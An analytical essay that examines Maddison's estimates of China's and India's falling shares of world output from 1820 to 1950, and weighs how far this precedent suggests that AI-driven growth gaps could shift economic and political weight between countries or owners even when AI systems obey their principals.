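# The Great Divergence as a precedent for losing world share through slower growth

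## The argument from the Great Divergence, and the terms it needs

In 1820 China produced about a third of the world's output and India about a sixth; by 1950 each produced less than a twentieth. Western Europe's share rose from 23 percent in 1820 to about 33 percent in 1913, then fell to 26 percent by 1950. The United States' share rose from under 2 percent in 1820 to 27 percent in 1950. These estimates come from *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy*, by the British economist Angus Maddison.

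This shift is part of what economic historians call the Great Divergence, which has lately also been used as a precedent. China's share of the world economy seems to have fallen to a twentieth because other economies grew faster for long enough, without anyone having to seize or destroy China's economy. If that is right, the same thing could happen to other societies, and AI might make it happen quickly. This inference rests on several separate claims, some much weaker than others, and evaluating them requires a few terms from national accounting.

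### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Bolt and van Zanden, economic historians who have extended Maddison's long-run series, describe three ways to calculate it. One can add up everyone's income (wages, rents, profits and interest), all spending on final goods, or what each industry produces minus the inputs it bought from other industries. Without that subtraction, flour would count twice, once when the mill sells it and again in the price of bread. The figures for 1820 are far from complete for all three methods, so historians estimate GDP from tax records, censuses, wages, prices and trade returns.

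A comparison between countries also needs a common currency. Market exchange rates are a poor way to convert, because the same money buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. Housing and local transport do not cross borders, so trade does little to even out their prices. Statisticians correct for this by converting at purchasing power parity (PPP), the ratio of what a comparable basket of goods costs in each country. The resulting unit is the international dollar, which buys in a given country roughly what a US dollar buys in the United States, according to the World Bank's *What is an “international dollar”?*. By the numbers in Our World in Data's *What are international dollars?* (2025), India's GDP per person in 2023 was about 2,500 dollars at market rates, one twenty-ninth of the American figure, but about 9,200 in international dollars, or one eighth.

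Maddison measured output in 1990 international dollars. He set each country's level of output for that year, then used estimated growth rates to calculate earlier levels. A small error in a growth rate therefore compounds over the 170 years back to 1820. Bolt and van Zanden give the 1820 estimates for South and Southeast Asia the lowest of their four quality grades, and those for East Asia the second-lowest.

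Income per person is GDP divided by population. It is an average, and it leaves open who gets what. An economy's share of world output is its GDP divided by the GDP of the world, with both at PPP. Population connects the two:

share of world output = share of world population × (income per person ÷ world average income per person)

China shows why it is useful to separate a country's share of world population from its relative income. In 1820, by Maddison's estimate, China's income per person was 600 dollars, against a world average of 667. It produced a third of the world's output mainly because it had about 37 percent of the world's people. The United States was about twice as rich per person but produced less than 2 percent of world output. By 1950, China's income per person was 448 dollars, against a world average of 2,111, and its share of world population had fallen to about 22 percent.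 Its relative income had fallen much more than its population share.

A country can also lose world share while its economy grows. If two economies start at equal size and one grows at 1 percent a year and the other at 2, after seventy years the slower one has doubled and the faster one has quadrupled. The slower one's share of their joint output has fallen from half to a third. Between 1820 and 1950, India's total output roughly doubled and its income per person rose from 533 to 619 dollars, but world output rose nearly eightfold, so India's share fell. Part of that fall is only a change of borders, since the 1950 figure leaves out Pakistan and Bangladesh. China did worse. Its total output barely grew over the same period, and its income per person fell by a quarter.

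### The name, and the comparison with AI

The Great Divergence was the widening of the gap in income and output between the industrializing economies of the West and the rest of the world, above all China and India. Samuel Huntington used the phrase in 1996, and the historian Kenneth Pomeranz made it standard with his book *The Great Divergence* (2000), in which he argues that the most advanced parts of China kept level with those of Europe until about 1800. Other historians disagree about the date. Some think Europe began to pull ahead in the sixteenth century or earlier. Stephen Broadberry and Runzhuo Zhai put the start around 1700, while Jack Goldstone, in a 2021 review of the evidence, puts it after 1750 and possibly after 1800. But the gap became far wider after 1820. *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014) estimates that the richest countries were about five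 times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy by 1950.

The starting date affects how large the loss of share looks. China's share rose from about 22 percent in 1700 to a third in 1820 as its population grew, so a count that begins in 1820 starts near a high point. India's share had already fallen by then, from about 24 percent in 1700 to 16 percent.

Two recent works apply the Great Divergence to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The paper partly argues for American leadership in AI, and it sets aside any AI that could do all human tasks. Tom Davidson considers that case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025), an essay for Forethought,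 which researches the transition to advanced AI. He thinks the leading country might come to produce nearly all of the world's output, but only if it could stop others from copying its technology. He calls the essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

### Six premises

The argument from the precedent, taken one step at a time, goes like this:

1. China's and India's shares of world output fell by about as much as the estimates indicate.
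2. Modest differences in growth were enough to do it. Measured against the world as a whole, the average shortfall comes to about 1.5 percentage points a year for China and about 1 point for India.
3. The loss of output share brought a loss of power. Societies that had been large and independent became unable to set their own terms with the countries that had outgrown them.
4. Recovery was slow, and it depended on being able to copy what the leading economies had already worked out.
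5. A larger growth gap does the same thing in less time.
6. AI could open such a gap, between countries or between the owners of AI systems.

If all six hold, a country, firm or person could lose most of its economic and political weight within a few decades or less, even while growing richer and without anyone attacking or robbing it.

The claim about larger gaps (premise 5) is arithmetic. A gap ten times as wide produces the same fall in about a tenth of the time, so the fall that took China 130 years would take 13 at a gap of roughly fifteen points. The figures for the historical fall are less certain. *Purchasing Power Disparity before 1914* compares prices from the period instead of projecting back from 1990, and finds that Northwest Europe was further ahead of Asia than the standard estimates show. If that result holds for the early nineteenth century, Asia had less share to lose. But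 China's estimated share dropped by a factor of seven, so only a very large correction would eliminate the fall.

The step from output to power (premise 3) is the most vulnerable part of the argument, because the causation may run the other way. The East India Company ruled Bengal decades before 1820, so a large part of India had lost its independence before most of the measured fall in share. Maddison writes that nationalist politicians in China, India and Indonesia "rightly considered colonial policy a major barrier" to their countries' economic performance. To the extent that he is right, weakness caused slow growth as well as resulting from it, and the episode is a poor test of what slow growth does by itself.

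More recently, the European Union's share of world GDP fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, but no outside power governs it. Europe may well have less influence than it did. Still, a region can lose about half its share and remain rich and self-governing, at least for forty-five years and among countries that mostly leave one another's territory alone. Someone who relies on the precedent has to explain why the next case would resemble nineteenth-century China more than recent Europe.

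The record on recovery (premise 4) is mixed. China's share was 4.6 percent in both 1950 and 1973, while India's slipped further, to 3.1 percent. By 2003 China had reached 15 percent, still less than half of its share in 1820. Maddison attributes the Asian surge to heavy investment in physical and human capital, more trade, foreign investment and faster transfer of technology. He expected China's surge to last because the country was still so far behind the technical frontier. On his account, being behind helps a country grow fast, provided it can copy the leaders' methods. The OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*, a summary of his long-run findings, describes divergence as "dominant but not inexorable". The precedent therefore supports predicting a lasting loss of share only where something keeps the followers from copying the leaders.

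Whether AI would open a gap of this kind (premise 6) depends partly on how much it raises growth, and forecasts of that vary widely. Those that the Council of Economic Advisers collects range from about 1 percent of extra GDP after ten years to growth of 45 percent a year, the latter for AI that can do every human task. An extra 1 percent over a decade is a tenth of a percentage point a year. Even if one country got all of that and the others none, the gap would be about a tenth of the one that separated India from the world average. The argument therefore needs growth well above the lowest forecasts. It also needs the gains to be unequal, because growth at the same rate everywhere leaves every country's share unchanged.

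### Owners whose AI systems obey them

Unlike many worries about AI, this argument does not require systems that disobey, deceive or steal. Davidson's Forethought essay argues that a country can become dominant simply by outgrowing the others, without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. He thinks it unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", that a single company could do the same. The reasoning also applies to anyone who owns AI systems and lives on what those systems earn.

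An AI system's principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf it acts. Even if every system faithfully does what its principal wants, principals still want different things. In an example with invented rates, two owners each have AI-run businesses worth 100 that earn 20 percent a year. Of every 20 earned, the spender consumes 15 and reinvests 5, while the reinvestor consumes 2 and reinvests 18. After twenty years, the spender's holdings have grown to about 265 and the reinvestor's to about 2,740, so the spender's share of their combined holdings has fallen from half to 9 percent.

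Nobody took anything from the spender, and every system followed its instructions. For about the first seventeen years the spender had more to live on than the reinvestor, so it would be hard to say when the choice was obviously a mistake. A faithful adviser could have explained all this in advance, and the spender might reasonably have kept spending. A state can be in the same position, for example if it spends its AI revenue on pensions while a rival uses its own to build factories and data centres. Making AI systems obedient protects principals against their own systems, but it doesn't keep the principals' relative sizes steady.

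How much the spender has lost depends on what the spender cares about. Someone who wants only a comfortable life, and whose property stays safe, loses very little by owning a falling share of a growing total. The share matters for things in fixed supply, such as land, because the reinvestor can now outbid the spender every time. It also matters for political influence and the means of defending property, which depend on how much one side has relative to the other. This last point relies again on the doubtful step from output to power, but here the owners may live under the same laws. Qing China had no such protection, but a working legal system could shield a small owner from a large one, unless the large owner becomes able to change the laws.

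The two-owner example also differs from the history in that the spender and the reinvestor have the same technology and differ only in how much they save. The example represents the Great Divergence fairly if Asia fell behind mainly because it accumulated less capital. But if the main reason was that steam power and factory methods were slow to reach Asia, the precedent is evidence about unequal access to technology, and much weaker evidence about owners who all have the same AI and spend different amounts of what it earns.

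## How reliable the estimates of Chinese and Indian output are

For a country without national accounts, such as China or India in 1820, Maddison's method comes down to a multiplication:

output = population × income per person, in international dollars at 1990 prices

Angus Maddison estimated China's output in 1820 at about 229 billion dollars by multiplying a population of 381 million by output of 600 dollars per person. That is 33 percent of his world total of about 695 billion. A fair amount of evidence supports the population figure, but much less supports the figure for output per person.

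### Where the 600 dollars comes from

Maddison's *Chinese Economic Performance in the Long Run* (1998) explains how he arrived at the figure, which he called a guesstimate. He assumed that China and Europe had about the same income per person in the first century AD and put it at 450 dollars, slightly above the 400 or so that economic historians commonly treat as bare subsistence. He then judged that Chinese income grew by about a third, to 600 dollars, under the Song dynasty (960–1280), when rice farming expanded in the south, internal trade increased and printed books spread better farming methods. He held income roughly level through the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368–1911) because the economist Dwight Perkins had found that grain output per person was steady over those centuries, and Gilbert Rozman had found little change in the share of people living in towns.

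So the income figure for 1820 is a figure for 1280 carried forward by more than five centuries. *China's GDP Per Capita from the Han Dynasty to Communist Times* (Deng and O'Brien, 2016) tabulates Maddison's series, which puts income per person at 600 dollars at every date from 1300 to 1850. Maddison has 160 million people in 1600, 138 million in 1700 and 381 million in 1820, so Chinese output goes from 96 billion dollars to 83 billion and then to 229 billion. The near-tripling of output after 1700 comes entirely from population growth. It assumes that 243 million more people found enough land and work to keep output per person unchanged.

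Maddison had more evidence for later dates. He started from estimates of Chinese GDP for 1990 and 1933 and filled in the years between with official figures and his revisions of them. For 1913 to 1933, he used specialists' estimates of growth in each sector. According to Deng and O'Brien, he then simply applied the 1913–33 growth rate to 1870–1913.

Maddison knew that his estimate of 600 dollars for Song China rested on thin evidence. He thought a rough number was still worth having because historians were already making large claims about Song prosperity in terms too vague to test, and numbers at least let readers see how far two people disagree. That seems right, but anyone who copies the 600 dollars into a new table can easily leave out the word "guesstimate".

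### Whether Chinese records can support an estimate at all

The economic historians Kent Deng and Patrick O'Brien think such estimates cannot work for imperial China. They argue, among other things, that an exchange rate designed to compare what yuan and dollars bought in 1990 has no clear meaning for a peasant household in 1500. To illustrate this, they converted Maddison's incomes into rice for China and wheat for Europe, at 1990 prices. By this measure, Chinese living standards were above European ones for six or seven centuries, until the middle of the nineteenth century. They don't believe this result either, and they call the test crude. It shows that the comparison depends on the unit used, but not that a broad basket of goods is as poor a unit as a single grain.

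Deng and O'Brien (2017) also argue, in *Why Maddison was Wrong*, that the available Chinese data are too fragmentary, ambiguous and insecure to show when China fell behind. Jan Luiten van Zanden, who helps to maintain Maddison's database, and Debin Ma replied in the same journal a few months later with *What Makes Maddison Right* (2017). They see Maddison's work as a series of approximations that later researchers improve as data and methods allow, and they count criticism as part of that process. They say the work was never mainly about being right or wrong.

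Much of this disagreement is about whether a bad estimate is better than none, which depends on what the estimate is for. Determining whether the Yangzi delta, China's richest region, fell behind Holland in 1650 or in 1750 requires income estimates accurate to perhaps 10 or 20 percent, but much larger errors are tolerable when judging whether China's share of world output collapsed between 1820 and 1950. Deng and O'Brien aim their criticism at the first kind of use, and it is far more damaging to that use than to the second.

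Nor have they softened. O'Brien and Deng (2025), in *The Kuznetsian paradigm for the study of China's economic history*, still hold that comparing China with Europe involves huge margins of error. (The adjective comes from Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounts.)

### Rebuilding Chinese output from land, grain and salt

*China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, by Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li (2017; published in a journal in 2018), is the most serious attempt to replace Maddison's assumption with data. It estimates Chinese output every ten years from 980 to 1840, with gaps between dynasties. The estimates draw on official treatises and court annals, privately written histories, and gazetteers, which are handbooks describing a single province or county.

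They estimated agricultural output by multiplying the area of cultivated land by the grain yield per unit of land. For industry, they used production figures where officials or later historians had recorded them, as with salt and iron. For services, they used the size of the army and civil service, the volume of farm and craft goods that reached the market, and the share of people in towns as a guide to housing. They turned each sector into an index, weighted the indices by each sector's share of output in 1840, and used the result to project an 1840 GDP estimate backwards. Agriculture makes up about two-thirds of the 1840 total, so the land and grain figures matter most.

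Broadberry and colleagues acknowledge that the official records have problems. The first Ming emperor had his officials register people and land, then fixed his revenue on the result, so later registers no longer followed real changes. They correct for this from other sources where they can, and attach margins of error to the results. For population they cite Perkins's margins, which narrow from about 10 percent either way in 1393 to 6 percent in the mid-nineteenth century. For total output under the Ming they claim margins of 5 to 15 percent. These margins are informed judgements and are not based on sampling theory.

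Estimating output mostly from land and yields also makes the total less sensitive to population errors. In Maddison's calculation, overestimating the population by 10 percent raises estimated output by 10 percent. With land and yields, the same error changes the total little but lowers estimated income per person. This is an advantage when estimating a country's share of world output, which depends on the total.

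The advantage depends on the quality of the land data, which Deng and O'Brien (2021) examined in detail in *The Kuznetsian Paradigm for the Study of Modern Economic History*. In 1393 the Ming treasury listed 851 million mu of farmland as liable for tax (a standard mu is a fifteenth of a hectare), but two years earlier it had taxed only 388 million. In 1712 the Qing emperor permanently capped the land tax, which removed most of the state's reason to keep measuring farmland. Officials also adjusted the mu for soil quality, so the mu on tax registers varied in area. For Ming yields, Broadberry and colleagues relied on a historian who had generalized to the whole empire from 37 rice-growing areas in the south and eight localities in the north. Deng and O'Brien also object that Broadberry and colleagues graded the reliability of their own numbers.

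Broadberry and colleagues had already answered the general charge that such estimates depend on assumptions. They wrote that throwing away such rich records for that reason would be an astonishing act of neglect, and that historians who rely on descriptions also have to assume that the surviving documents are typical. Both points are fair, but neither establishes how large the errors are.

In *China's GDP*, the economist Peter Solar (2021) noticed that the new series implied a government share of more than 35 percent of GDP in the early fifteenth century, whereas European governments before the twentieth century rarely spent more than 10 percent in peacetime. The Ming army had at most 1.8 million soldiers out of perhaps 14 million working men, and soldiers earned about as much as day labourers, which suggests a first estimate of 10 to 15 percent. Many soldiers also spent time growing their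 own food, so the series probably counted some of that grain twice. With a more plausible government sector, Solar's estimates of income per person are about 25 percent lower than the series for the early Ming and 15 percent lower for the late Ming.

In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021) acknowledge that their Ming figures had wrongly included other spending, such as the cost of the royal household. They corrected this, gave government less weight in 1840 and raised the Ming estimate of cultivated land by 9 percent. These changes lowered estimated income per person by an average of 13.8 percent for the Ming period but only 2.3 percent for the Qing. They point out that 13.8 percent is within their original margins of error. But they also report a cut of 10.5 percent for the decades after 1490, so the cut before then must have averaged about 18 percent,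 which is outside those margins.

One implausible ratio went unnoticed in a published article, which is a little worrying because the other sectors are harder to check this way. But the largest errors were four centuries before 1820, and the correction barely changed the Qing figures.

Solar's other criticisms bear more directly on the nineteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues estimated income per person in 1840 at 599 dollars, almost the same as Maddison's 600. Solar prefers 535, based on other recent estimates for 1840 and 1850. Broadberry and colleagues reply that this is still above their own lower-bound estimate of 470. Recent estimates for the mid-nineteenth century therefore run from about 470 to 600 dollars, and Maddison's guess, at the top of that range, was reasonable but perhaps too high.

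Maddison's estimate that Chinese income per person was flat before 1820 has held up less well. With Solar's corrections, it falls from 874 dollars in 1700 to 576 in 1800. If these figures are right and the rest of Maddison's world estimates are unchanged, China already produced about 30 percent of world output in 1700, not 22 percent, and most of the eighteenth-century rise in its share disappears. Solar doubts that China was so rich in 1700. Historians describe the preceding decades as a depression, and he suspects that farmers were working the land less intensively after war and famine had killed about a fifth of the population, which a calculation from land area would miss. He also thinks the population figure for 1700 may be too low. Solar's October 2021 working paper, *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, which has the same title as the restatement, argues that the date of the divergence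 depends on which population series one uses, and recommends "considerable skepticism" about the estimates.

The lowest figure for China's population in 1700, 56 million, comes from uncorrected official counts. Using it in Maddison's calculation, which multiplies population by output per person, would cut China's share of world output to about 10 percent. Few historians accept those counts. For 1820, the published population estimates that Deng and O'Brien collect differ by only 6 percent, from 361 to 383 million. Claims about China's share in 1700 are therefore much weaker than claims about its share in 1820.

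### India from 1600 to 1871

The Indian estimates have been criticized less than the Chinese ones, though the records are no better. In *India and the great divergence*, Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta (2015) estimated Indian GDP sector by sector for 1600 to 1871 and combined it with population estimates. India has more early wage data than China, so they could estimate agricultural output from demand, inferring food consumption from wages and food prices. They find that Indian income per person declined steadily through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and then levelled off. It was over 60 percent of the British level in 1600 and less than 15 percent by 1871.

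The estimates are weakest at the starting point. Much of the evidence on wages around 1600 comes from the *Ain-i-Akbari*, an administrative survey of the Mughal empire, which records official norms that may differ from what employers paid. An earlier draft of the estimates, Broadberry and Gupta's *Indian GDP, 1600-1871* (2010), gives some idea of how much the early figures can change. It put India at more than 80 percent of the British level as late as 1650. But it also put India below 15 percent in 1871, so the revision changed the estimated size of India's decline but hardly changed the final level.

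Most of the fall in India's relative income comes from growth in British income, which is better documented. In 1600, British income per person was about 1,080 dollars and India's was about 60 percent of that, or roughly 650 dollars. By 1850, British income had reached about 3,000 dollars. If Indian income had stayed at 650 dollars, it would still have fallen to 22 percent of the British level. The conclusion that India fell far behind therefore doesn't depend on the finding that Indians became poorer.

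The work on India supports Maddison's view that India's share of world output began to decline before 1820, but it can't date the decline closely. According to work cited by Broadberry and colleagues, grain wages (the amount of grain a day's pay would buy) in India's richer regions stayed close to British and Dutch levels until the end of the seventeenth century, somewhat later than the GDP series alone would suggest.

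### What the choice of benchmark year does

The choice of 1990 as the year for comparing prices also affects all of these incomes. Suppose a new price survey finds that China is 20 percent poorer relative to the United States than the 1990 comparison implied. If researchers rescale the whole series to match, China's income falls by 20 percent in every earlier year as well. Its 1820 income would drop from 600 dollars to 480 without any new evidence about 1820.

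A country's growth between two benchmark years often doesn't match the change in its relative position, though in principle it should. The two differ because people buy different things as they get richer, relative prices shift, and both price surveys and growth rates contain errors. *Rebasing 'Maddison'* (Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues, 2018) puts Swiss income per person in 1872 at 67 percent of the American level using benchmarks closer to the time, but at over 150 percent when projecting back from 2011.

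They responded by using several benchmarks at once, including historical comparisons for 36 of the 77 countries with estimates before 1950. The database changed its method six years later, when Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, tested three approaches against independent comparisons of income from before 1940. Moving the single benchmark from 1990 to 2011 did not improve the early figures, probably because 2011 is even further from that period. Using many modern benchmarks put a large number of countries below subsistence in the early years, which is hard to believe because their populations survived. Bolt and van Zanden therefore kept 1990 as the best compromise, used the 2011 prices only for the period after 1990, and adjusted the early American and British figures with a comparison for 1909.

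That is a reason to prefer the 1990 figures to the alternatives, but it only weakly supports their accuracy. The 1990 comparison is less reliable for China than for most countries because, as Deng and O'Brien note, China took part in none of the international price surveys before 1993, so Maddison had to rely on estimates by individual researchers.

### How wrong China's share could be

The effect of all this on China's share in 1820 is easy to calculate. Take Maddison's 229 billion dollars for China out of his world total, and the rest of the world produced about 466 billion. Keep that fixed, along with the 381 million people, and vary only Chinese income per person:

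| Income per person in China, 1820 | Chinese output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 400 dollars (bare subsistence) | 152 billion | 25% |
| 450 dollars | 171 billion | 27% |
| 600 dollars (Maddison) | 229 billion | 33% |
| 900 dollars | 343 billion | 42% |

China's share changes proportionally less than its estimated income, because China is a large part of the world total, which rises or falls with it. The 900-dollar case is probably too high for 1820, since it is about what Solar's corrected series gives for the supposed peak in 1700. A share between 28 and 33 percent fits the recent estimates of income. Raising or lowering the population by Perkins's 6 percent changes the share by only about one percentage point.

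Chinese income can't have been much below the low estimate, because China's growing population of 381 million had to produce enough to live on. In Maddison's dollars, that minimum was a quarter of world output. The minimum doesn't depend on tax registers or grain yields, but China's share does depend on the figures for everyone else. If Western Europe was 50 percent richer than Maddison thought, in line with direct price comparisons that put Northwest Europe further ahead of Asia, China's share was just under 30 percent at 600 dollars per person and about 24 percent at 450 dollars.

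Maddison's estimates put China's share of world output at 4.6 percent in 1950. If Chinese income that year was really twice his estimate, and the Chinese of 1820 lived at bare subsistence, the share still fell from 25 percent in 1820 to 9 percent in 1950, a loss of nearly two-thirds. Both assumptions make the decline smaller, and both imply larger errors than anyone has good grounds to assume.

The conclusion that India lost world share also still holds if the income estimate is wrong, though by a smaller margin than for China. Maddison's estimate that India produced 16 percent of world output in 1820 uses an income of 533 dollars per person. If that figure were off by the same proportions as in the 450 and 900 dollar cases for China, income would be 400 or 800 dollars and India's share would be about 12 or 22 percent. Even 12 percent is more than twice India's share in 1950.

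Rankings are less reliable. If China's output per person in 1820 was 600 dollars, it had 33 percent of world output and Western Europe had 23 percent. At 450 dollars China leads by only two percentage points, and at 400 it is slightly behind. The claim that China was the world's largest economy in 1820 is safe as a comparison with other single countries, since only an unlikely pair of errors would bring India level. It is much less safe as a comparison with Western Europe as a whole. The difference between 33 percent and 31 is too small to support any conclusion.

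The important facts for the precedent are that China fell from somewhere between a quarter and two-fifths of world output to less than a tenth, and that India lost more than half of its share. Errors of this size make little difference to the growth gap because they are spread over 130 years. Starting China at 450 dollars instead of 600 lowers its average growth shortfall against the world from about 1.5 percentage points a year to about 1.4.

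## How growth differences became share losses, 1820 to 1950

Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) gives output totals for each benchmark date, and dividing each economy's total by the world's produces these shares:

| Share of world output (percent) | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| India | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
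| Western Europe | 21.9 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| United Kingdom (also counted in Western Europe) | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

China's 1950 figure includes a small upward revision that Maddison made a few years after the 2003 tables, which have 4.5 percent. India means the whole subcontinent up to 1913, but only the Republic of India in 1950.

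### From a growth gap to a lost share

An economy's share of world output is awkward to follow over time because its own output is also part of the world total. Comparing its output with that of the rest of the world is simpler. An economy with a share s produces s ÷ (1 − s) times as much as the rest of the world combined. For China in 1820, that ratio was 0.329 ÷ 0.671, or 0.49.

Suppose the economy grows at one steady rate and the rest of the world at a faster one. The difference between the two rates is the growth gap, and the ratio shrinks by the same proportion every year:

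ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^(−gap × t)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the time needed to get from one share to another:

years = ln(starting ratio ÷ final ratio) ÷ gap

The formula measures the gap in log points, which are based on continuous compounding. At growth rates of one or two percent a year, a log point is nearly the same as an ordinary percentage point.

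China's ratio fell from 0.49 in 1820 to 0.048 in 1950, a factor of 10.2. The natural logarithm of 10.2 is 2.32, which over 130 years gives an average growth gap of about 1.8 percentage points a year. India's ratio fell from 0.191 to 0.044, a factor of 4.4, which gives a gap of about 1.1 points a year. The gaps with the whole world are smaller, at about 1.5 points for China and 1 point for India, because the world average includes each country's own slow growth.

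Since ln 2 is 0.693, the same formula shows that the ratio halves in about 69 years at a growth gap of one percentage point, and in 39 years at China's gap of 1.8 points. When the share is large, halving the ratio reduces the share by somewhat less than half. From 33 percent, three successive halvings of the ratio take the share to 20, 11 and 6 percent, so the first lowers it by thirteen percentage points and the third by only five.

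An economy that grows more slowly than the rest of the world loses roughly gap × s × (1 − s) of world output in a year, where gap is the difference in growth rates and s is the economy's share. At a gap of 1.8 points, an economy with a third of world output loses 0.4 percentage points of share a year, while one with a twentieth loses less than 0.1. More than half of China's loss, in percentage points, came before 1870, but the smaller loss from 1870 to 1913 does not imply that the gap narrowed. A constant gap of 1.8 points would have put China at 16.7 percent in 1870 and 8.5 percent in 1913, very close to the estimates of 17.1 and 8.8.

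Raising the estimate of China's 1820 income from 450 to 900 dollars per person increases its average growth gap only from 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points. The economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimate was higher still, putting China roughly level with Western Europe in 1800. Maddison distrusted it because Bairoch's source notes were thinnest for Asia and Latin America and often cited his own unpublished estimates. But even if China had matched Maddison's Western European average of 1,204 dollars in 1820, which would have given it half of world output, the gap would be only 2.3 points.

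### Correcting for India's borders

India's 1.1 points is slightly too high because Partition in 1947 separated Pakistan, which then included Bangladesh, from India. Maddison's regional tables count Pakistan and Bangladesh under "Other Asia" from 1950, which helps explain why that group's population more than doubles between 1913 and 1950.

A like-for-like comparison requires a rough estimate of the whole subcontinent's output in 1950. Undivided India's population grew from about 304 million in 1913 to 387 million in 1940, and at the same rate would have reached about 423 million by 1950. If output per person across the subcontinent matched the new Republic's 619 dollars, total output was about 262 billion dollars, or 4.9 percent of the world total. Average incomes in Pakistan and Bangladesh may have been somewhat different, but a 10 percent error in the subcontinent's output would change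 its share by only about half a percentage point.

Using 4.9 percent instead of 4.2 gives India an average gap of 1.0 points and a halving time of 69 years. The correction matters much more for 1913 to 1950, when it raises India's estimated output growth from 0.2 percent a year to about 0.7 percent and reduces the gap from 1.7 points to a little over one.

Another drawback of measuring each country against the rest of the world is that China and India are in each other's comparison groups. The economies outside China and India grew by about 2.0 percent a year between 1820 and 1950. China grew about 2.0 percentage points a year more slowly than they did, and India, with its borders corrected, about 1.3 points more slowly.

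### War and slow growth in three periods

The average gap covers very different periods, and wars reduced Chinese output in some of them. This table breaks the gap down by period, using the corrected figure for India in 1950. Entries are in percent or percentage points a year, and some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the figures shown because of rounding.

| Period | Growth of China | Growth of world outside China | China's gap | Growth of India | Growth of world outside India | India's gap |
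|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1820–1950 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

China's output shrank between 1820 and 1870, from 229 billion dollars to 190 billion. Its population fell from 381 million to 358 million, and estimated income per person fell from 600 dollars to 530. The largest cause was probably the Taiping war of 1850–64, a civil war between the Qing dynasty and a rebel state called the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom. It killed tens of millions of people and devastated much of the lower Yangzi, the richest part of the country.

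China's output fell by a sixth between 1820 and 1870, a period that included the Taiping Rebellion, but its share of world output fell mainly because other economies grew. Output outside China almost doubled over those fifty years. If Chinese output had stayed at its 1820 level, China's share would still have fallen to about 20 percent by 1870, compared with the actual 17. In logarithms, China's own shrinkage accounts for about a fifth of the fall in its output relative to the rest of the world, and growth elsewhere accounts for the rest.

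Assuming that China's output would have stayed flat from 1820 to 1870 in peacetime may be too pessimistic. *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* puts Chinese output growth at 0.41 percent a year from 1500 to 1820. If that rate had continued until 1870, China would have had 23 percent of world output that year. With its actual growth rates after 1870, it would then have had 6.6 percent in 1950 instead of 4.6 percent.

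That would have made China's economy nearly 50% larger in 1950, but its share of the world economy would still have been only a fifth of its 1820 level. The calculation probably exaggerates the war's lasting effect on output. Other rebellions and natural disasters also reduced output in these decades, and some of the growth after 1870 was recovery, so growth would have been slower if the earlier losses had been smaller.

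In the Chinese record, the period from 1870 to 1913 comes closest to showing the effect of slow growth alone. China lost a war with Japan in 1894–95, and foreign armies occupied Beijing in 1900, but its output still grew by 0.6 percent a year over the period. Its share of world output halved because the rest of the world grew by 2.3 percent a year.

The evidence for this period is also weak, because Maddison projected his 1870 figure from later growth. If Chinese income in 1870 was still 600 dollars per person, China's growth gap was about 1.5 points before 1870 and 2.0 after. China's economy would still have grown between 1870 and 1913, but more slowly than Maddison estimated, and its share would have fallen faster. The near-identical gaps in the table for the first two periods therefore partly reflect Maddison's assumption, though the average gap from 1820 to 1913 doesn't depend on it.

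Between 1913 and 1950, Chinese output hardly changed. Warlords fought over the country after the Qing dynasty fell, Japan invaded, and a civil war ended only in 1949. Meanwhile the population grew by about 0.6 percent a year, so income per person fell from 552 dollars to 448. The rest of the world went through two world wars and the Great Depression, and its growth slowed from 2.3 percent a year to 1.9, but the gap between its growth rate and China's still widened.

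India's record is less extreme. In 1820–70 it was already falling behind economies other than China by 1.2 points a year. Its gap with the whole world outside India was only 0.6 points because China's contraction held down growth in that group.

### How much of the loss was population

Between 1820 and 1913, China's share of world output fell by a factor of 3.7. This is the product of a 1.5-fold fall in its share of world population, from 36.6 to 24.4 percent, and a 2.5-fold fall in its income per person relative to the world average.

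To say how much of the decline came from each, one can take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 3.72 is 1.31, and the logarithm of 1.50 is 0.40, so about 31 percent of China's decline came from a population that grew more slowly than the world's. The same calculation for India gives 22 percent. (India's share of world population fell from 20.1 to 17.0 percent, and stopping in 1913 avoids the change of borders.)

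The population effect was strongest when China was at war. It accounts for about 40 percent of China's share loss between 1820 and 1870, when the population shrank, and 22 percent between 1870 and 1913.

The rest came from a fall in both countries' income per person relative to the world average. Between 1820 and 1913, Chinese income per person fell by 8 percent. Indian income per person rose by 26 percent, all of it after 1870, but the world average rose from 667 dollars to 1,525, so India fell from 80 percent of the average to 44 percent.

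A country's share of world output can fall because its population grows more slowly than the rest of the world's or because its output per person does. In the first case, the country may be no poorer or less productive than before, and its output per person may even be growing faster than elsewhere. Its smaller share still matters for anything that depends on total output. Only a fall in relative income shows that the country is falling behind in what each person can produce.

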